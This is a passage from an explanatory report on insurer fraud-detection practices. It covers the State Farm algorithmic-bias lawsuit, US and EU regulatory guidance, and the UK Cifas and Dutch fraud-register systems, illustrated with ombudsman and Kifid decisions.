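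The comparison is striking because the two houses had so much in common, but it is only one pair of claims. Different adjusters may have handled them, or the damage inside may have differed in ways the complaint leaves out. Neither woman says that State Farm accused her of fraud or told her that software had flagged her claim. They inferred it from how the company treated them.

### The survey of 799 policyholders

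The lawsuit also relies on a survey that the polling company YouGov carried out in 2021. It covered 799 homeowners whom State Farm insured in six Midwestern states, including Illinois. Of these, 648 were white and 151 were Black.

| Experience reported | White | Black | How often chance alone would produce such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid within a month | 39% | 30% | Less than 5% of the time |
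| State Farm asked for more documents | 46% | 64% | Less than 1% of the time |
| The claim took three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | Less than 10% of the time |

The last column shows statistical significance, the probability that a survey of this size would show a gap this large by chance if State Farm treated both groups alike. Researchers usually want a figure below 5%, so the difference in contacts is weaker evidence than the other two. The answers about contacts are also unclear because the complaint's two categories, "one-to-three" and "three or more", both include three.

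The size of each gap is uncertain because only 151 respondents were Black. If the respondents were a simple random sample, the real gap in document requests would probably be between about 9 and 27 percentage points, and the gap in prompt payment between about 1 and 17.

The survey is decent evidence that Black customers had a harder time, but much weaker evidence of why, because respondents could report only what happened to them and could not see a fraud score.

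State Farm could have treated customers of all races alike and still produced the survey's results. If it asked for more documents on 70% of roof claims and 40% of other claims, and roofs made up 80% of Black respondents' claims and 20% of white respondents' claims, it would have asked 64% of Black customers and 46% of white customers for more documents, as in the survey. The two groups' claims probably did not differ that much, but several smaller differences could add up to the same gap. It is unclear from the complaint whether YouGov adjusted its figures for claim type or size.

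Employees could also produce this pattern without any software. *Where State Farm Sees ‘a Lot of Fraud,’ Black Customers See Discrimination*, a New York Times article, reports that a witness in a separate discrimination case against State Farm, brought by a Mr Williams, agreed to give an inside account of how the company treated Black customers. A company spokesman told the newspaper that recent allegations of discrimination "do not reflect the State Farm culture".

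Huskey's lawyers overstate their case when they argue that the software is the only plausible cause because every home claim passes through it. Adjusters also handle the slow claims and make many of the requests. The proposed class is also too broad, since it covers any Black customer in the six states who waited more than a month, had three or more contacts, or had to send more documents. That describes 134 of the 151 Black respondents, and at least 61% of the white respondents meet the same conditions apart from race. Most of these people may have had an ordinary slow claim.

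### How a fraud model could discriminate

A model can treat racial groups differently without being given anyone's race, because other details, such as postcode in a segregated city, can stand in for it. The law firm Alston & Bird reports in *Insurance Insights* (2026) that several lawsuits over property claims now rely on this theory. The alleged stand-ins include voices, names and credit scores.

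Past investigations can also bias a model. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent. The insurer investigates 1,000 random claims in the first and 500 in the second. It finds ten frauds in the first and five in the second. Its records now show twice as much fraud in the first neighbourhood, although the true rates are identical. A model trained on those records would send even more investigators there.

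State Farm could test for both problems. It has the claims data, and it could estimate customers' race from the census tract where they live, which the plaintiffs call a standard approach. It could then compare how often the software flags similar claims from Black and white customers. To learn how many *honest* customers the software flags in each group, State Farm would also need to investigate a random control group.

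The plaintiffs want a court to order State Farm to monitor or audit its tools, according to *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, a page by Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, one of the law firms representing them.

### The claim that survived

The plaintiffs are suing under the Fair Housing Act, a federal law against housing discrimination, on a theory called disparate impact. Under this theory, a policy that looks neutral can be unlawful if it burdens one racial group more than others without a good enough reason, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that anyone at State Farm intended to discriminate.

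The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Act in 2015 but required the plaintiff to identify a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal link between them. A disparity alone is not enough, because companies might otherwise adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. If the plaintiff establishes all three, the company can try to justify the policy, and the plaintiff can answer that a less discriminatory one would serve the same purpose.

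State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Virginia Kendall ruled on 11 September 2023, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023):

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State Farm made a home "unavailable" because of race (section 3604(a)) | Dismissed | Damage and lost value are not enough. Wynn said she lost the use of her home, but not when, or that State Farm's delay was the cause. |
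| State Farm discriminated in a service connected with the sale of a home (section 3604(b)) | Survived | Mortgage lenders require home insurance, and it remains a connected service after the buyer moves in. |
| State Farm discriminated in financial assistance for housing (section 3605) | Dismissed | A 1992 appeal ruling held that insurance is not financial assistance. |
| Huskey's request for an order changing State Farm's practices | Dismissed | She no longer had a State Farm policy, so the practices no longer threatened her. |

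State Farm criticised the survey's answer categories and argued that the results might not have been adjusted for factors other than race. Kendall replied that plaintiffs need only a plausible disparity at this stage, not an "airtight" one. She accepted that the use of automated claims tools was a specific policy, and found the causal link plausible because the plaintiffs alleged that fraud algorithms are prone to bias. Like the judge in Hayden's case, she was not deciding whether the allegations were true.

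The company also relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which stops general federal laws from interfering with state insurance regulation. Kendall saw no conflict, because Illinois also bans racial discrimination by insurers. But State Farm can raise the argument again if the case depends on whether its claims practices are actuarially sound, meaning justified by risk statistics. State Farm has said it will show a non-discriminatory business reason for its practices. *Amid Climate Crisis, Insurers’ Increased Use of AI Raises Concern For Policyholders* (Capital & Main, 2026) reports that the company still denies breaking federal law.

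The surviving claim is open to challenge because Kendall extended the 1992 ruling, in which the appeal court deferred to the federal housing department's reading of an ambiguous law. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way. It left older rulings in place, but State Farm could argue that courts should not extend this one to claims handling.

### The search for the software

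The case then moved to discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. The plaintiffs had based their description of State Farm's system on public statements. State Farm had disclosed that it licensed a program called Technology Analytics for Claims, which searches the text of claims for signs of fraud. It had also been a customer of Salesforce and Duck Creek, whose products can automate claims work. The plaintiffs alleged that State Farm used these or similar tools to sort home claims, but they had no direct evidence of how it did so.

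In February 2024, the plaintiffs and State Farm disagreed about what the company should disclose first. Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani found the plaintiffs' request too broad and State Farm's proposal, which covered only machine learning and AI, too narrow. His order appears in the docket published with the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. State Farm's wording might have excluded a fraud filter like Bank of America's.

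Harjani also noted that neither he nor the plaintiffs knew whether the tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools before examining how they worked, and deferred data on customers' claims to a second phase. This sequence saves effort if no such tools exist, but it delays the data that could best test for discrimination.

The plaintiffs sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to seven suppliers, including Salesforce, Duck Creek and the data firm Verisk. State Farm asked for a protective order, and on 11 April 2024 a new magistrate judge, Jeffrey Gilbert, put the subpoenas on hold while he considered the request.

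The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025) records Judge Gilbert's rulings of 14 January 2025. He granted State Farm a protective order "without prejudice", so the plaintiffs may ask again. He refused most of their request to force State Farm to disclose more, but gave guidance on how it might add to its earlier answers. He also decided which topics the plaintiffs could raise when questioning State Farm's representatives under oath. The court had originally wanted that questioning finished by August 2024, but Gilbert was still asking for dates. He explained his reasons at the hearing and did not repeat them in the written order.

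State Farm has said that publishing details of its claims process would help fraudsters. This is a weaker reason to withhold those details from the plaintiffs' lawyers, because in November 2023 the court approved a confidentiality order that both sides had agreed to.

According to the Clearinghouse, discovery was continuing in February 2026 and the court had not certified a class. Some press accounts differ. Bailey, in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*, writes that a judge refused to dismiss the case "in March", apparently meaning March 2026. The only such ruling in the Clearinghouse's account is Kendall's, and State Farm answered the complaint a month later, so a new motion to dismiss would be unusual. Insurance Insider's *Will State Farm’s AI discrimination suit break the regulatory dam?*, from November 2025, places the lawsuit in state court and describes it as close to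 trial. Huskey sued in federal court, and the January 2025 order still concerned the first phase of discovery.

In October 2025 Illinois sued State Farm for allegedly refusing to comply with a state examination of its home insurance business, according to the Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Sues to Force State Farm to Turn Over Homeowners* (2025). Capital & Main reports that Los Angeles County has asked for every document describing how State Farm uses AI to review claims, after complaints from victims of the January 2025 wildfires.

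Courts elsewhere have ordered insurers to disclose more, though their rulings don't bind the judge in Illinois. In March 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Minnesota gave a health insurer 21 days to produce some documents in a case about AI and refused care (Law360, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). In August, Rabb's *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits* (2026) described an Alabama Supreme Court ruling that State Farm must hand over its claims-handling procedures under court review.

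A lawsuit in Alabama may provide a second test of the allegations about race. Several homeowners filed *Kelly v. State Farm* in federal court there in October 2025, also alleging that the company's claims software disadvantages Black customers, according to Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*.

### What supervisors ask of insurers

Many other insurers are also interested in these tools. In surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates American state regulators, 88% of car insurers and 70% of home insurers said they were using AI, planning to or exploring it. About four in ten home insurers named fraud detection as a purpose. In a later survey, 92% of health insurers said the same about AI, and nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias, as Bailey reports. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, found in 2024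 that half of non-life insurers in Europe already used AI.

The NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023 states that existing laws, including those against unfair discrimination, apply to decisions insurers make with AI. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for managing their AI, expressly including its use in claims and fraud detection. They should also test for errors and bias, supervise their suppliers and have a process for telling consumers that they use AI. By August 2025, 24 states had adopted the bulletin, according to Insurance Insider.

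General notice of this kind is of little use to someone in Wynn's position. If a website had said that the company uses AI in claims, she still would not have known whether it had flagged her own claim.

In March 2026 the NAIC began testing questions that regulators can ask insurers. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* lists four parts: how much AI the insurer uses, how it manages the risks, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. The NAIC planned to adopt a final version in November 2026. It has also widened the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. This matters for fraud because many models that score claims use older types of machine learning that an insurer might not call AI.

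This tool could show a regulator what Huskey's lawyers have struggled to find out. But regulators do not have to use it, as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* explains, and Illinois is not among the 12 pilot states. Policyholders are unlikely to see the answers because states plan to keep them confidential under their powers to examine insurers, according to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*.

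Insurers' trade bodies have resisted a stricter model law, telling the NAIC that existing insurance law already covers AI and that customers gain from faster settlements. They have a point about the law, since Illinois already bans racial discrimination and unfair delay. But these bans are hard to enforce if nobody outside the insurer can measure whose claims its software delays.

Some states are going further. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026) reports a proposal that would also require insurers to be able to halt unauthorised actions by AI. In Florida, state representative Hillary Cassel has sponsored a bill to have people make the final decision on claims. She says she is concerned about wrongful denials, but a rule limited to denials would not have helped Huskey or Wynn while they waited.

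EIOPA published an opinion in August 2025, addressed to national supervisors. It covers uses of AI in insurance that the EU's AI Act does not class as high-risk, which include most claims screening. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to these uses and creates no new duties. It recommends that insurers check their data for bias, keep records, have staff oversee the system, be able to explain its results to customers in plain language, and give customers a way to seek redress if an AI system has harmed them. The opinion goes further than the American bulletin in helping customers contest decisions, but it does not say that an insurer must tell a customer about a fraud flag.

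### How a policyholder can complain

A homeowner with a stalled claim in the United States has several options, and most of them deal with the delay or the money without revealing the flag:

| Route | What it can achieve | Would it reveal a fraud flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Written complaint to the insurer | A reason for the delay and a list of missing documents | Only if the insurer chooses to say |
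| Complaint to the state insurance department | A formal reply from the insurer, and possibly action against it | The department may find out, but the customer may see only the reply |
| Appraisal under the policy | A decision on what the damage is worth | No |
| Lawsuit | Payment of the claim and sometimes extra damages | Possibly, through discovery |

The customer can start by asking which documents are missing, why the insurer needs each one and whether a special investigation unit is handling the claim. The insurer might not answer the last question. A demand to answer questions under oath strongly suggests that the unit is involved, although insurers also use such interviews to settle other doubts about a claim.

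Illinois's insurance code treats ignoring a customer's messages as an improper practice. The same applies to failing to make a good-faith attempt at a prompt and fair settlement once the insurer's liability is reasonably clear. If a home claim is still open after 75 days, the insurer generally has to explain the delay in writing. A letter saying only that the claim is still under review would give the customer very little information, but a regulator could ask for more.

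Only the state's insurance director can punish these improper practices. Customers can sue for what they are owed under the policy, and a court can add legal costs and a limited penalty if the insurer's delay was "vexatious and unreasonable". An insurer that suspected fraud would probably cite that suspicion to justify the delay, and the customer might then learn of the flag for the first time.

British policyholders can contest an insurer's suspicion more easily. If an insurer has not resolved a complaint within eight weeks, the customer can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman, which is independent, can order the insurer to pay. It can also review evidence the insurer wants to withhold from the customer, so it can check whether the suspicion was reasonable even if the customer never sees the score.

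## Shared fraud databases in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands

An insurer that suspects a customer of fraud may delay the claim and also report the customer to a shared fraud database, which may lead other firms to refuse them a mortgage, a bank account or a job. The largest such database in the UK belongs to Cifas, a not-for-profit body with nearly 800 members. Each record, called a marker, can stay there for up to six years, and the firm that files it does not have to tell the customer. The Financial Ombudsman Service can order a firm to remove a wrong marker, but in decisions from late 2025 and 2026 it awarded a few hundred pounds to customers who had asked for thousands. Dutch banks and insurers share a similar register, but their rules also require them to weigh the harm to a customer before adding that customer to it.

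### How one firm's suspicion spreads

Suppose a lender wrongly concludes that a customer has altered a bank statement. The mistake can spread like this:

1. The lender refuses the loan and files a marker with Cifas, giving the customer's name, address, date of birth and other details.
2. The customer applies for a mortgage from a bank that is also a member. The bank checks the database and finds the marker.
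3. The bank makes further enquiries and may refuse the mortgage. If the customer already has an account there, the bank may review that too.
4. The customer applies for a job. Members can also check the database when they hire, so the employer may find the same marker.

According to Cifas' *Information for Consumers*, a Cifas member that finds a marker "must not simply reject an application" and has to investigate whether the applicant's personal details are correct. This can protect victims of identity theft, but it does much less for our customer, whose name and address are correct. To discover the lender's mistake, the bank would have to look at the statement itself.

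The refusals can also look like stronger evidence than they are. Three organisations may have turned the customer away by the end of this example, but only the lender examined the statement.

Sharing these records is useful because a fraudster whom one bank refuses can try another the same afternoon. Without a warning, the second bank has to detect the fraud itself. Cifas says its services helped businesses prevent more than £2.4 billion of fraud losses in 2025.

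### What firms report to Cifas

Members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). They added more than 220,000 in the first half of 2026, which was also a record for those months, as the organisation announced in Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). The main categories are:

| Category | Meaning | Cases in 2025 | January to June 2026 |
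|---|---|---|---|
| Identity fraud | Someone uses a false identity or another person's details. | Over 242,000 | Nearly 130,000 |
| Facility takeover | A thief takes control of someone's existing account. | Over 78,000 | Nearly 40,000 |
| Misuse of facility | The genuine account holder misuses the account. | Over 106,000 | About 43,000 |
| False application | A genuine applicant gives false information or leaves out something important. | At most about 18,000 | No figure |

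The last figure for misuse is an estimate based on Cifas' statement that just over 13,000 cases made up 30% of that category. The figure for false applications is the 2025 total minus the other three categories.

The total includes victims as well as accused customers. Identity fraud and takeovers made up 72% of cases in 2025, and the person whose details appear in such a case is often a victim. Cifas records victims so that members take extra care with applications in their names, which can delay genuine applications. Misuse of facility is the largest category in which a firm accuses its own customer. If 1% of the 2025 misuse cases were wrong, firms would have made more than 1,000 false accusations that year. The real error rate does not appear to be public.

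Many misuse cases concern money mules, who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts. More than half of the mule cases in early 2026 involved people under 30. Some mules may not know they are moving stolen money, because criminals recruit them through fake jobs or deliberately overpay online sellers. A student who sends back an overpayment for a bicycle may have moved stolen money, so the bank needs evidence of what the student knew.

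### The evidence a firm needs

A member can file a marker against a customer only if it meets four conditions. Ombudsmen repeat the first in their decisions, and Chambers and Partners' *Blacklisted* (2022) sets out the other three:

- The firm has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or attempted an identified fraud or financial crime.
- Its evidence is "clear, relevant and rigorous", and good enough that the firm could confidently report the person to the police.
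- The conduct fits one of Cifas' categories.
- The firm has refused, withdrawn or ended a product because of the fraud, unless it has a duty to provide the product or the customer has already received its full benefit.

A firm needs more than a hunch to list a customer in a shared fraud database, though it does not need a conviction. A fraud score alone should rarely be enough, because it does not show what the customer did.

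The firm does not have to warn the customer. The Financial Ombudsman Service held in *DRN-6094969* that the bank Halifax could file a marker without telling the customer or explaining why. Halifax had told him when he applied for a mortgage that it might share information with fraud prevention agencies. UK law has separate rules on notice when a bank closes an account, but a bank can file a marker without closing the account.

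Cifas' guide for consumers does not explain whether software or employees file markers and search the database. Members probably leave much of the matching to software, because there are more than 1,200 new cases a day and details such as device identifiers to compare. The duty to investigate should stop them from letting software refuse everyone with a marker. Such a refusal might also count as a solely automated decision under data protection law.

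### Challenging a marker

A person who suspects that a firm has reported them can take the following steps:

1. **Request the data.** Cifas provides a copy of its records free of charge. The person has to supply six years of addresses and two proofs of identity. The reply gives a reference number for the marker.
2. **Complain to the firm that filed it.** The person explains why the marker is wrong and sends any supporting documents. The firm can take up to eight weeks to reply, according to Cifas, and can amend or delete the marker.
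3. **Ask Cifas for a review.** Cifas reviews the case independently, but only after the firm has given its final response.
4. **Go to the ombudsman.** The service considers complaints about a financial firm that filed a marker, but not complaints about Cifas itself.
5. **Go to court.** A customer who rejects the ombudsman's decision can still sue. A customer who accepts it makes it legally binding.

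The customer can also complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Some customers may not need to go to court, since solicitors can often get an unlawful marker removed, according to Chambers and Partners' article.

The second step is difficult for someone who does not know the firm's evidence. In the ombudsman's *DRN-5623832*, a customer, Mrs A, said she could not provide evidence because she did not know why the firm had filed the marker. Someone who learns only that the category is "false application" may have to guess which line of the form caused the problem.

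The ombudsman can ask the firm for much more. *Fraud markers*, the Financial Ombudsman Service's guidance for businesses, lists recordings of calls with the customer, account statements, login records and any reports from other banks. The firm also has to explain why it thinks the customer was complicit in the fraud.

### Markers that firms admitted were wrong

The ombudsman publishes its decisions with an initial in place of the customer's name. In several recent decisions, the firm had already withdrawn the marker and the dispute was mostly about money.

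Moneybarn, a car finance company, supplied a used car to Mr K in November 2022. By March 2023 the agreement was over and he owed nothing. In January 2025 a financial services firm withdrew a job offer, and he discovered that Moneybarn had filed a marker against him. The company admitted its mistake, removed the marker in April and offered him £100, but he asked for £10,000 to £15,000.

In ombudsman decision *DRN-6056923*, Mr K received £650 in total. An email from the employer confirmed that it had withdrawn his job offer because of the Cifas marker. But his credit report showed defaults on at least three accounts, and the ombudsman thought the employer might have rejected him for those anyway, so she could not say that he had lost money "solely because of the Cifas marker".

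That test is hard to meet. The employer had also written that it could not complete its background checks, so nobody knows how it would have judged the defaults. Mr K could instead be compensated for the lost chance. If he had a 30% chance of getting and keeping a job worth £10,000 to him, the lost chance would be worth £3,000. The percentage would be a guess, but awarding nothing for the job treats the chance as zero.

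Because Moneybarn had admitted the mistake, the ombudsman did not investigate how it happened. The published decision therefore does not show whether an employee or a computer system was responsible, or whether the same fault affected other customers.

The ombudsman's decision *DRN-6003168* concerns a mistaken fraud marker that lasted about three years. Think Money, which provides bank accounts, reported Mr L for a false application in 2022 and accepted that it had been wrong after he complained in August 2025. It offered him £150, arguing that he had not been left without banking because it had let him open another account in 2023, while its own marker was still in place. The ombudsman raised the total to £250, although Mr L had no evidence of a financial loss, because a false accusation of fraud was upsetting in itself.

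Virgin Money mistakenly filed a fraud marker against a landlord who applied for a mortgage in February 2024. The bank had tried to verify his bank statement and was told that it had been altered, so it also refused the mortgage. A year later he sent an identical copy. This time the check confirmed that the statement was genuine, and the bank removed the marker within the month.

In the ombudsman's decision *DRN-6094320*, Virgin Money no longer had any record of the first check, so it could not tell whether it had made the error or received wrong information. It had also told the customer first that the marker was a mistake and then that it was not. He estimated his losses at about £125,000 but received £250. Some of the losses belonged to his companies, and other lenders had offered mortgages while the marker was still in place. Those offers are good evidence that a marker does not always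 lead to refusal, but they do not show whether he paid more for the loans.

### Markers that firms defended

A firm that defends a marker has to show that its evidence met Cifas' standard. Santander failed to do this in the ombudsman's decision *DRN-5946650*.

Mr G applied to Santander for a loan in July 2024. His name and several other details matched information from fraudulent applications at other firms. Santander refused the loan and reported a false identity. When he complained, it asked him to bring identification to a branch, but he did not want to.

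The ombudsman understood why the matches had worried Santander, but she found that the bank had relied only on other firms' information, without investigating whether this application was fraudulent. By then Santander seemed to accept that the application was genuine, yet it still defended the marker. She ordered the bank to remove the marker and pay him £200, partly because the marker had caused him difficulty with a remortgage.

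This case shows how suspicion can spread across several firms. The matches may have occurred because fraudsters had used Mr G's details before. If so, earlier frauds against him helped produce a marker that made other lenders suspicious of him. A phone call or a request for documents before filing might have prevented the marker.

HSBC's evidence was accurate but did not prove dishonesty. Miss P had left her university address off two current account applications, and the bank filed a marker each time, in March 2023 and March 2024. A lender had registered a default at that address, so the bank could argue that she was hiding the default. She found out about the markers in May 2025, after having trouble opening accounts elsewhere.

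The ombudsman service's investigator agreed with HSBC at first, but the ombudsman ruled against the bank in the final decision, *DRN-5984856*. Miss P had disclosed her current address, where there was also a default, and it would make little sense to hide one bad debt and reveal another. The ombudsman also thought it normal for a former student to regard university accommodation as temporary. HSBC had to remove both markers and pay £200.

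Halifax, by contrast, kept its marker against Mr O. It had already paid out his mortgage when it reviewed his tax documents and concluded that somebody had altered them. The ombudsman examined the documents and agreed that they did not reflect his real income and tax. Genuine tax records would have settled the matter, but Mr O refused to provide them when Halifax and the ombudsman service's investigator each asked. He argued that the bank should have asked before it reported him. He had a point about the order of events, but it did not rebut the evidence that the documents were false.

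Barclays also kept a marker against Mr A, who had disputed more than 100 payments. The bank gave him provisional credit, but took it back after investigating and deciding that he had made the payments. He said he had sold his iPhone and that the buyer must have got into his account. Barclays' records showed that the disputed payments came from the same iPhone and internet address as payments he accepted as his own, including some made after the supposed sale.

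In *DRN-6249413*, the ombudsman had to decide whether Mr A had knowingly made false claims, because a customer can also dispute a payment they have forgotten. The number of payments made an innocent mistake unlikely, and Mr A had paid money into the account during the period when they were made. Barclays had evidence about the individual customer, unlike Bank of America, which used a filter.

### What customers received

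A further decision, the ombudsman's *DRN-6168203*, concerned a Barclays customer called Mr V. The bank admitted that his marker was a mistake and removed it within three weeks of his complaint. He asked for up to £3,000, partly because he had cancelled a mortgage appointment after learning of the marker. The ombudsman thought the £200 that Barclays had offered was enough. The eight outcomes were:

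| Firm and customer | What happened to the marker | What the customer claimed | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moneybarn, Mr K | Firm admitted error and removed it | £10,000 to £15,000 | £650 |
| Virgin Money, Mr L | Firm removed it after a second check | About £125,000 | £250 |
| Think Money, Mr L | Firm admitted error and removed it | No sum given | £250 |
| Barclays, Mr V | Firm admitted error and removed it | £1,500 to £3,000 | £200 |
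| Santander, Mr G | Ombudsman ordered removal | No sum given | £200 |
| HSBC, Miss P | Ombudsman ordered removal of both | No sum given | £200 |
| Halifax, Mr O | Stayed in place | No sum given | Nothing |
| Barclays, Mr A | Stayed in place | No sum given | £200 for a separate credit-file error |

Mr K received at most 6.5% of what he asked for, and Virgin Money's customer received 0.2%. Their claims may have been too high, but the burden of proof also shifted during each case from the firm, which had to justify the marker, to the customer, who had to prove the loss it caused. Another firm usually holds the evidence of that loss, and it may have had several reasons for refusing the customer.

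Cifas' rule against automatic refusals makes compensation harder to obtain. In Mr K's case, the ombudsman reasoned that other businesses should not rely on a marker alone, so Moneybarn was not wholly responsible if they did. That is partly fair, because an employer that ignores the rule shares the blame, but firms file markers to influence what other firms do. Mr K could end up with Moneybarn and the employer blaming each other.

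A customer can improve their chances by asking each firm that turns them away to give its reasons in writing. Cifas says the firm should explain a refusal and name any fraud prevention service it used. A letter saying that the application would otherwise have succeeded would be much stronger evidence than a list of refusals.

### How often challenges succeed

No success rate for challenges to Cifas markers appears to be public. The ombudsman publishes how many complaints it upholds, but its guidance on fraud markers gives no separate figure for complaints about them. Six of the eight customers in the table had their markers removed, but these cases were chosen for their different outcomes, so they cannot be used to estimate the usual rate.

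Even an official count of upheld complaints would miss some wrong markers. It would leave out Mr V, whose complaint the ombudsman did not uphold because Barclays had already offered enough money, although everyone agreed that the marker was wrong. It would also leave out customers who persuaded a firm to remove a marker without going to the ombudsman, and those who still do not know they have one.

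### The Dutch register

Dutch banks, insurers (including health insurers), mortgage lenders and finance companies warn one another through the Extern Verwijzingsregister, or External Referral Register. The current rules are in the *Protocol Incidentenwaarschuwingssysteem Financiële Instellingen 2026* (2026), which the Verbond van Verzekeraars, the insurers' association, wrote with four other industry bodies. The system needs a permit from the Dutch data protection authority because entries can amount to records of crimes.

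Each firm records the details of an incident in its own incident register, which only its security department can open. It then puts the person's identifying details in the shared register. An employee at another firm who searches for that person sees only whether there is a match. That firm's security department can ask the first firm's security department for the facts. This arrangement limits who can see the accusation and lets the second firm check it.

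The protocol argues that fraudsters rarely stop at one firm and that no alternative to a shared warning system would work. It also points out that a listed person can still get a basic bank account and basic health insurance. However, that person may struggle to get a mortgage or insure a car.

A ruling on appeal from Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, sets out the three requirements for a listing (Kifid (2024) applied the 2021 version of the protocol):

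- The person's conduct threatened, or could threaten, a financial firm, its customers or staff, or the integrity of the financial sector.
- The firm has sufficiently established that the person was involved. In principle it should also report any crime to the police.
- The listing is proportionate, meaning that the need to warn other firms outweighs the harm to the person.

Kifid (2025) explained that a reasonable suspicion of fraud does not meet the second requirement without supporting evidence. Cifas similarly demands rigorous evidence, and it is hard to say which standard is stricter in practice. The third requirement is a clearer difference, because under it a Dutch firm can have proof of fraud and still have to leave the customer off the register.

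Dutch insurers register only some of the frauds they detect. In 2024 they detected more than 9,000, according to NL Times' *Dutch insurers detect record 9,000 fraud cases, prevent €96 million losses* (2025), but made 3,567 entries in the register, according to Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Factsheet fraude verzekeraars 2025* (2025). In the other cases, they took measures such as refusing the claim or cancelling the policy. Kifid handled 12 cases about fraud and listings that year, about one for every 300 entries. The small number of challenges at Kifid does not show that the other entries were correct.

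### How long a listing should last

A Dutch listing can last up to eight years, two years longer than a Cifas marker. But the firm has to apply the proportionality test a second time to choose the period, and Kifid can shorten it even when the customer did commit fraud.

The 2024 appeal concerned a man who bought two homes at about the same time with loans from different lenders. He gave the bank ABN AMRO an employer's statement that put his income at €48,724. The other lender received a statement from the same employer, with the same date, that put it at €29,203. ABN AMRO ended its relationship with him and listed him for eight years. Kifid's disputes committee cut the listing to five years, partly because he had already lost his mortgage and had to sell his home.

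ABN AMRO appealed, arguing that only serious conduct qualifies for the register, so eight years should be the normal period unless the customer shows special circumstances. The notes to the protocol gave this argument some support, because they described eight years as justified in principle. The bank also argued that a common starting point would help banks treat customers consistently, and that the man would have lost his home even without a listing.

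The appeal committee rejected the bank's approach and kept the period at five years. It held that a standard period would leave the customer to find reasons for a shorter one and conflict with the legal duty to keep personal data no longer than necessary. The firm must weigh the interests in each case, and may arrive at eight years.

ABN AMRO's concern about consistency was reasonable, since two committees could easily choose different listing periods for similar customers. To address this, one insurer uses a scoring table and then adjusts the result. One of its customers lost a bag on a beach in Valencia and first said she had walked away from it. After the insurer told her that the policy did not cover valuables left unattended, she said she had been sitting beside it. The insurer listed her for one year instead of the five years indicated by the table. In 2025 Kifid found that she had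 deliberately changed her story, and it upheld the listing.

Other recent cases have had mixed outcomes. In Kifid's *Uitspraak 2024-0007* (2024), homeowners blamed a storm for damage to boards on their house, although photographs showed that some of the boards had been missing since 2021. Kifid agreed that this was fraud but reduced one owner's listing from five years to three.

A couple with an ING mortgage had to accept the full eight years in the shared fraud database. They blamed their accountant for false business accounts, but Kifid (2026) thought they had knowingly taken the risk. They had paid the accountant €12,100 for work that did not match the invoice and had signed a statement that their information was correct. Kifid also noted that they had jobs and a basic bank account, and could still approach lenders outside the system.

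Courts can also review listings. In January 2025 a Rotterdam court refused requests from a firm called Columbus and one individual to make the insurer Allianz remove or shorten their listings. Allianz had a recording of a phone call that it said showed Columbus altering medical information to obtain compensation. The court refused the requests even though Allianz had withdrawn a separate accusation of fraud (Rechtbank Rotterdam, *Vonnis Rb. Rotterdam 6 januari 2025*, 2025).

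Mr O and Mr A, the two British customers whose markers stayed in place, had no similar argument about duration. In both cases the ombudsman considered whether the marker was justified, but not whether a shorter one would have been enough.

### The chalet fire

In July 2026 Kifid ordered an insurer to remove a listing altogether. The case began when a fire destroyed a man's chalet on a Dutch campsite. A loss adjuster put the damage at €125,000 in February 2025. Two days later, the insurers' joint fraud centre passed on an anonymous tip that the owner had set the fire himself and was telling people so.

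The insurer, Zevenwouden, hired investigators, who interviewed him twice. It then accused him of lying to obtain a payout. By June it had listed him in its own registers and the shared one, cancelled his insurance and demanded that he pay the cost of the investigation.

Zevenwouden had to prove that he had deliberately misled it. Kifid (2026) went through the evidence:

| Zevenwouden's argument | Kifid's answer |
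|---|---|
| The anonymous caller knew about his petrol purchase, his higher insurance cover and an earlier fire. | These details were correct, but they did not prove that he had lied about this fire. |
| Records from the campsite barrier did not match his account of his movements. | The night was chaotic and the interviews came weeks later. The order of events was consistent, and he had a receipt for the petrol. |
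| Other people, not he, had called for help. | The insurer could have asked the emergency services but did not. |
| The council was about to enforce a ban on living there, which would lower the chalet's value. | Nothing showed that he thought the ban applied to him, and he wanted to rent the chalet out, not sell it. |
| He had arranged a large increase in the insured sum. | An email from his broker did not show who had chosen the sum, and the insurer had not asked the broker. |

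Kifid also saw no evidence that anyone had started the fire deliberately. Several of Zevenwouden's arguments failed because it had not made a simple enquiry. Santander, similarly, had not checked whether Mr G's application was genuine. The suspicion came from an anonymous caller rather than a fraud score, but an insurer that started with a score would have needed the same kind of proof.

Kifid ordered Zevenwouden to pay the €125,000 with interest and €1,450 towards his legal costs. The insurer also had to delete him from all four registers, withdraw its report to the fraud centre, drop its demand for the investigation costs and restore his insurance if he wanted it. He did not recover his rent for temporary housing because he had supplied no proof of it. The decision came 13 months after the insurer's letter announcing the measures against him.

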